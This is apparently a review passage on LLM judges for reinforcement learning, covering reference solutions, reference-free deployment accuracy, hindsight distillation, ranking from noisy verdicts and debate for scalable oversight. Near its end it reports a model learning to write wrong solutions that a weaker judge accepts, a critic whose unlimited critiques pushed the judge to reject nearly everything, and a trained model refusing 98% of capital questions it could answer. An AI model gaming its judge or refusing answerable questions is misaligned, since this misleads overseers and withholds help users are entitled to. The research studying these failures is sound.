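In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used the same reference solutions to compare a model's roles as judge and teacher. They chose mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. In one run, a copy of the model judged how much progress each response made towards the solution, on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, a copy that had seen the solution acted as the teacher. Both trained models then went through the same further training, which rewarded only correct answers.

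The model first trained with the judge averaged 51.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for the one trained with the teacher. It scored higher than the teacher-trained model on all four. Rewarding only correct answers from the start gave an average of 48.2%. The judge and teacher runs used different training algorithms, so the role of the reference isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

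Xiang and colleagues also measured how often the judge mistook correct responses for incorrect ones or the reverse. On mathematics, its error rate, averaged over both kinds of response, was 17.8% when it had the right solution, 39.2% when it had none and 50.4% when it had the solution to another problem. Their main experiments didn't include a model trained by the judge without a solution, so they can't show how much of the better training result came from the more accurate judging.

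### The same training without the reference

All of these studies need the missing control, a run with the same starting model, questions, judge and number of training steps but no reference. Comparing a trained model with its starting point can't replace this control, because the judge, the other rewards and the practice itself can all improve the model even without the reference.

Sutawika and colleagues gave only one of their two judges the reference, but they also gave the judges different instructions, so the one-point gain combines the effects of the reference and the wording of the instructions.

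Small differences between runs can have large effects. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher that saw only the problem, and neither teacher nor student used thinking mode. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. Qiu and Agarwal point out that a teacher and student with identical inputs and weights agree exactly, so training should change nothing. Some other difference, perhaps in the prompts, probably caused the drop, so it should not be taken as a measure of the missing solution's value.

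Another possible control replaces the solution with one to a different problem, which keeps the prompt similar in length and form. Ichihara and colleagues found that solutions to other problems worked at least as well as the right ones. Qwen3-8B's score on the same competition rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solutions and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems. In two comparisons by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, however, accuracy was about 2 points lower with unrelated references of the same length than with the right ones.

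Giving the judge no reference solution is a fairer baseline than giving it an unrelated one. The judge may treat an unrelated solution as the correct answer and reject good responses, as the error rate of 50.4% suggests. A model trained by that judge would reflect the harm done by a misleading reference, so comparing it with the privileged run would exaggerate the benefit of a correct reference.

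Experimenters also have to decide whether to keep using the answer key elsewhere in training. If a program still rewards correct answers, the comparison measures what the judge's reference adds to that check. This is the relevant question for mathematics, where the best available estimate is the small gain found by Sutawika and colleagues. Medical advice and general requests have no such check, so the judge's reference can add more, and the gains of 2 to 8 points found by Shi and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues are the better guide.

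Experimenters should train each version several times and test it at several points in training, because the result of Qiu and Agarwal's comparison reversed between steps 20 and 100. They could also test whether more accurate verdicts produce better models by varying the judge's accuracy, for example by removing the reference from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the questions. If accuracy matters, the trained models should get steadily worse as more references are removed.

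## Judges that must work without a reference

A judge that checks a deployed chatbot's replies usually has no reference answer, because users choose the questions and nobody has answered them yet. During training, developers can choose questions with known answers.

### Three accuracies

Comparing a judge with and without a reference gives two accuracies, but deployment depends on another one:

| Accuracy | What the judge sees | Which questions |
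|---|---|---|
| Privileged, on a benchmark | Question, responses and reference | Questions with an answer key |
| Reference-free, on a benchmark | Question and responses | The same questions |
| Reference-free, in use | Question and responses | Whatever users send |

A judge's accuracy in use can differ from both benchmark figures because questions with answer keys aren't a random sample of what people ask. Someone could answer each of them, and the answer was usually short enough to check. The judge may also have seen popular benchmark questions during training. A judge without a reference relies heavily on its own ability to solve the question, so it will do worse on users' questions if it can solve fewer of them.

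For example, suppose a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time on questions it can solve and 55% of the time on the others. If it can solve 80% of a benchmark, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83%. If it can solve only 30% of the questions it is given in actual use, its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 55 = 65.5%, although the judge hasn't changed. Accuracy can also be higher in use than on the benchmark, because many everyday requests are easier than exam questions.

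Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, came close to measuring the difference. They collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. To screen models' answers, they built judges that work in three stages. The judge first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally decides whether the answer is correct. It repeats each stage three times and rejects the answer if any check fails.

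The judges first graded 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam without seeing the official answers. The most precise judge combined two models, and 40% of the answers it passed were right. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 87%, because the published percentages imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were right.

A judge of the same design passed answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. Subject experts, or the people who had asked the questions, were able to check 91 of these and found 10 (11%) correct. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that don't exist, which the judge did not detect.

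The judge may have been no worse at assessing individual answers than before. On the benchmark, the two-model judge passed about 25% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones, and 13% of the answers it passed were right. If those two rates stayed the same but 2.7% of all the answers were right, that share would fall to 11%. A developer therefore needs to know both how good the judge is and how often the judged model is right in use.

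Nie and colleagues also tested their judges on 30 other Stack Exchange questions and found about the same accuracy as on the exam. But those questions had known answers, so the test couldn't show how accurate the judges would be on unsolved questions.

A judge's accuracy can also fall over time, even if the questions stay the same. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge that had no reference. They used the correct answers only for measurement. As training went on, the judge's rewards rose, but its verdicts became less accurate and the model's own accuracy eventually declined. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

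### A privileged judge as a yardstick

Developers can estimate a reference-free judge's accuracy in use by taking a random sample of real inputs and paying experts to write or check a reference for each. A privileged judge then grades the responses using these references, and the developers count how often the reference-free judge agrees with it. This can be cheaper than having experts mark every response, because one reference works for any number of responses to the same question, including those from later models.

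The privileged judge's own mistakes then affect the measurement. Suppose that it is right with probability *a*, the reference-free judge is right with probability *r*, and each verdict is a choice between two responses. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

When *r* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.9, measured agreement is 70%, so the reference-free judge looks worse than it is. Developers who know *a* can correct for this.

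If the mistakes aren't independent, the error can be in either direction. Measured agreement could be as high as 85%, if the privileged judge errs only where the reference-free judge does, or as low as 65%, if it errs only where the other is right. The higher figure is more worrying, especially if both judges are the same model. Lee and colleagues found that many judges reject a reference that contradicts a firm belief. The reference-free version has the same belief and will tend to make the same mistake, which then counts as agreement.

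Using a different model as the yardstick reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different developers also share mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where they must follow the reference over their own belief to reach the right verdict. Experts should also check some of the yardstick's verdicts to estimate *a*.

Even a strong model judging without a reference is a poor replacement for a judge that has one. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave different scores and verdicts for most samples depending on whether it had a reference.

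### What can stand in for a reference

A judge without a reference answer can write its own, but this helps only when that answer is right. Other substitutes give the judge outside information or guidance on what to look for, or help developers see when not to trust it.

The strongest evidence is for giving the judge a source text. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a source raised accuracy far more than using a better judge did, and their later experiments show that the judge doesn't need all of it. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Retrieval can therefore return a good deal of irrelevant text as long as it includes the right passage, but retrieving only a wrong document is worse than retrieving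 nothing.

In these experiments, the researchers already had the right source, but a deployed judge has to find it. Sources also help mainly when a passage settles the question, and no passage is likely to settle whether a step in a new proof follows from the one before it.

A judge without the material it needs can make responses worse if a model revises them using its feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise responses that were supposed to meet a list of constraints. The responses met 84% of the constraints before revision, but only 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%.

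A model can also write a marking scheme without a reference. In the medical training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, such a scheme worked about as well as giving the judge a reference answer. Kumar and colleagues found that stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than anything else did, by 3.6 for each error-free answer, while the source text accounted for the whole gain in finding real errors. A scheme and a source may therefore work best together. But a scheme can be wrong for the same reason as a self-written reference. If the model left out the overlap in the counting problem, a judge using its scheme would give full marks to the answer 53.

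Developers can also estimate what share of the questions a judge can solve itself and avoid using it where that share is too low. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting judges decide which changes to a system's instructions to keep. Judges whose solving rate was too close to chance accepted changes that made the system worse. The one judge that had a high enough rate accepted no harmful changes but rejected some good ones.

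A judge's solving rate on a public benchmark often overstates its ability, partly because models may have memorised the answers. Chen and colleagues propose comparing it with the rate on a similar but less familiar benchmark, or estimating the solving rate from how well the judge grades. For four-option questions and a grading AUC of 0.74, their formula gives a solving rate of 61%. Both methods need questions with known answers, so neither shows how many of the users' questions the judge can solve.

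Having a judge attempt each question several times shows how consistent its answers are, without requiring reference answers. If it contradicts itself much more often on users' questions than on the benchmark, its accuracy in deployment is probably lower than its benchmark accuracy. Consistent answers don't establish accuracy, though, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

### Training a judge with hindsight

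Sometimes a reference becomes available only after the judge has had to decide. A funder comparing two research proposals doesn't know how either project will turn out, but the results, citations and follow-up work are available for older proposals. Developers could use these outcomes as privileged information, in the term's original sense, to improve a judge that will later see only proposals.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this with proposals in quantum research. They left the judge's weights alone and revised the written material it works from, which consists of marking criteria, conditional rules and notes on past cases. Each round has four steps:

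1. The judge, called the student, assesses proposals without any hindsight.
2. An analyser compares its assessments with the reference labels and collects the failures.
3. A teacher model with access to the later evidence works out why the student failed and revises the written material. If the student gave high marks for novelty to proposals that merely claimed it, for instance, the teacher can require evidence for such claims.
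4. A leakage screen rejects revisions that contain later outcomes, reference answers or conditions that nobody could check at the proposal stage. The remaining revisions must also improve results on proposals not used to write them.

The leakage screen is meant to make the judge learn general lessons instead of memorising results. A rule to favour a technique because papers on it were later widely cited should fail the screen, while a rule to look for a comparison with earlier methods should pass.

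Fan and colleagues tested whether hindsight mattered by running the same procedure with a teacher that saw only the proposals. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, picked the labelled winner of a pair in both orders.

| Version | Right in both orders |
|---|---|
| No revision | 56.7% |
| Revision without hindsight | 53.3% |
| Revision with hindsight | 66.7% |

Hindsight seems to have helped, but the test was small. The published scores for this task are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that it had 30 pairs. If so, the judge with hindsight-based revisions got only four more pairs right than the judge whose teacher had no hindsight. With three other models, the full method also beat no revision by 13 to 40 percentage points, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of hindsight from that of revision. When the judge scored proposals on criteria such as novelty,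 most of the improvement came from revision without hindsight.

The student was scored against labels from privileged judges, a panel of language models that could see the later evidence, and it may have learned their preferences along with any real foresight. Seven researchers also compared ten pairs of proposals each. A version of the system adapted to their tastes scored 0.693 with the method and 0.670 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, but that difference is too small to mean much with 70 comparisons.

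The leakage screen also can't remove information the judge absorbed during its original training, which may have included text about the published papers from which the proposals were reconstructed. A test on proposals whose results appeared after the model was trained would rule this out.

A simpler approach is to use known answers to reward a judge during training and then test it without them. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, and it became a more accurate judge. The judge in *JudgeLM* also trained with references, but it is designed to receive one when it grades, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts without one.

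### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Some uses of a judge don't depend on any single verdict. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, asked whether a judge without reference answers could rank models by accuracy. They took five benchmarks, removed the multiple-choice options and had gpt-oss-20b choose between two answers at a time. They then combined the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength based on its wins and losses.

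On four of the five benchmarks, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by accuracy was above 0.9, and only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. But in almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't determine the winner.

Averaging explains how this is possible. Suppose that model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 50%. When exactly one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability *q*, and otherwise it tosses a coin. A then wins a share of the comparisons equal to:

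A's win rate = ½ + ½(2q − 1)(A's accuracy − B's accuracy)

If the judge gets 80% of the decidable pairs right (*q* = 0.8) and guesses on the undecidable ones, A wins 56% of the comparisons. Over 500 questions, A would still finish ahead more than 99% of the time.

Averaging removes random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If the models' mistakes are independent, correctness can't decide half of the pairs in this example. If the judge chose B in 65% of those because of B's style, A's win rate would fall to 48.5% and B, the worse model, would rank first. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style and self-preference made little difference to their rankings.

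One bias even helped the judge o3. Some models keep going after their final answer, repeating it or inventing new questions. When the researchers added this kind of repetition to one of two answers that were both correct or both incorrect, o3 became much less likely to choose that answer. Weaker models repeated themselves more, so the bias favoured stronger models. It would not help o3 compare models that all stop when they should.

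The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of obscure factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them. When it compared answers in pairs, it put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it graded answers one at a time. Two other weak judges misordered about 38% and 42% when comparing in pairs, while random guessing would misorder 50%.

Nie and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion. When they ranked five models using six judges, the order changed erratically from one judge to the next, and four of the five models came first under at least one judge. These judges graded answers one at a time, which Remeli and Hardt also found unreliable with a weak judge. The models were also all strong, whereas Remeli and Hardt compared models of widely different ability and left out those with nearly equal accuracy. A reference-free ranking is therefore more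 trustworthy for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing between the strongest, and it can't show whether the top-ranked model performs well.

A student receiving a mark, or a user shown one of two answers, depends on a single verdict, so averaging over many verdicts doesn't help them. Training is an intermediate case because it combines many verdicts, but mistakes concentrated in one kind of question don't cancel out.

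In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, although its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%, even with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The model still knew most of the capitals, since it got 94% of them right when it was prevented from saying "I don't know".

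They also trained the model without a judge or an answer key, rewarding it for giving the answer that most of its attempts before training had agreed on. The model earned as much reward as it did when trained with the key, and this method avoided the refusals. It can work only where the model's most common answer is usually right.

### When debaters can read what the judge cannot

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Some experiments let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. These experiments measure how much accuracy the judge loses without the text, and how much of that loss debate can make up.

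*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of an LLM judge.

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole story | 92.5% |
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% |
| Arguments from one model, assigned either answer | 54% |
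| A debate between two models | 75.6% |

Without the story, the judge was guessing, and its accuracy was about 44 points lower than with the story. Debate recovered 28 of those points (62%), while hearing from one model recovered only 6. The judge became less accurate as that model became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so part of the recovery came from pieces of the missing text rather than from argument.

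Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to three sets of questions about articles hidden from the judge. Every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate was better than having neither the article nor a debate for all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B. If the relevant text is available, giving it to the judge is better than having other models argue about it.

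Often, though, the judge has all the text and still isn't good enough at the task. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-3.5, made no reliable difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and another criticise the solution, while a weaker model judged whether it was right. For three of five combinations of models, verdicts were better with the critic than with the solver alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked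 its claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single critique may be enough. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations.

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on claims about little-known scientific developments, again with nothing hidden. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

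A critic can also protect a judge from a model that is learning to exploit it. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic during training, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to the answer key. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution.
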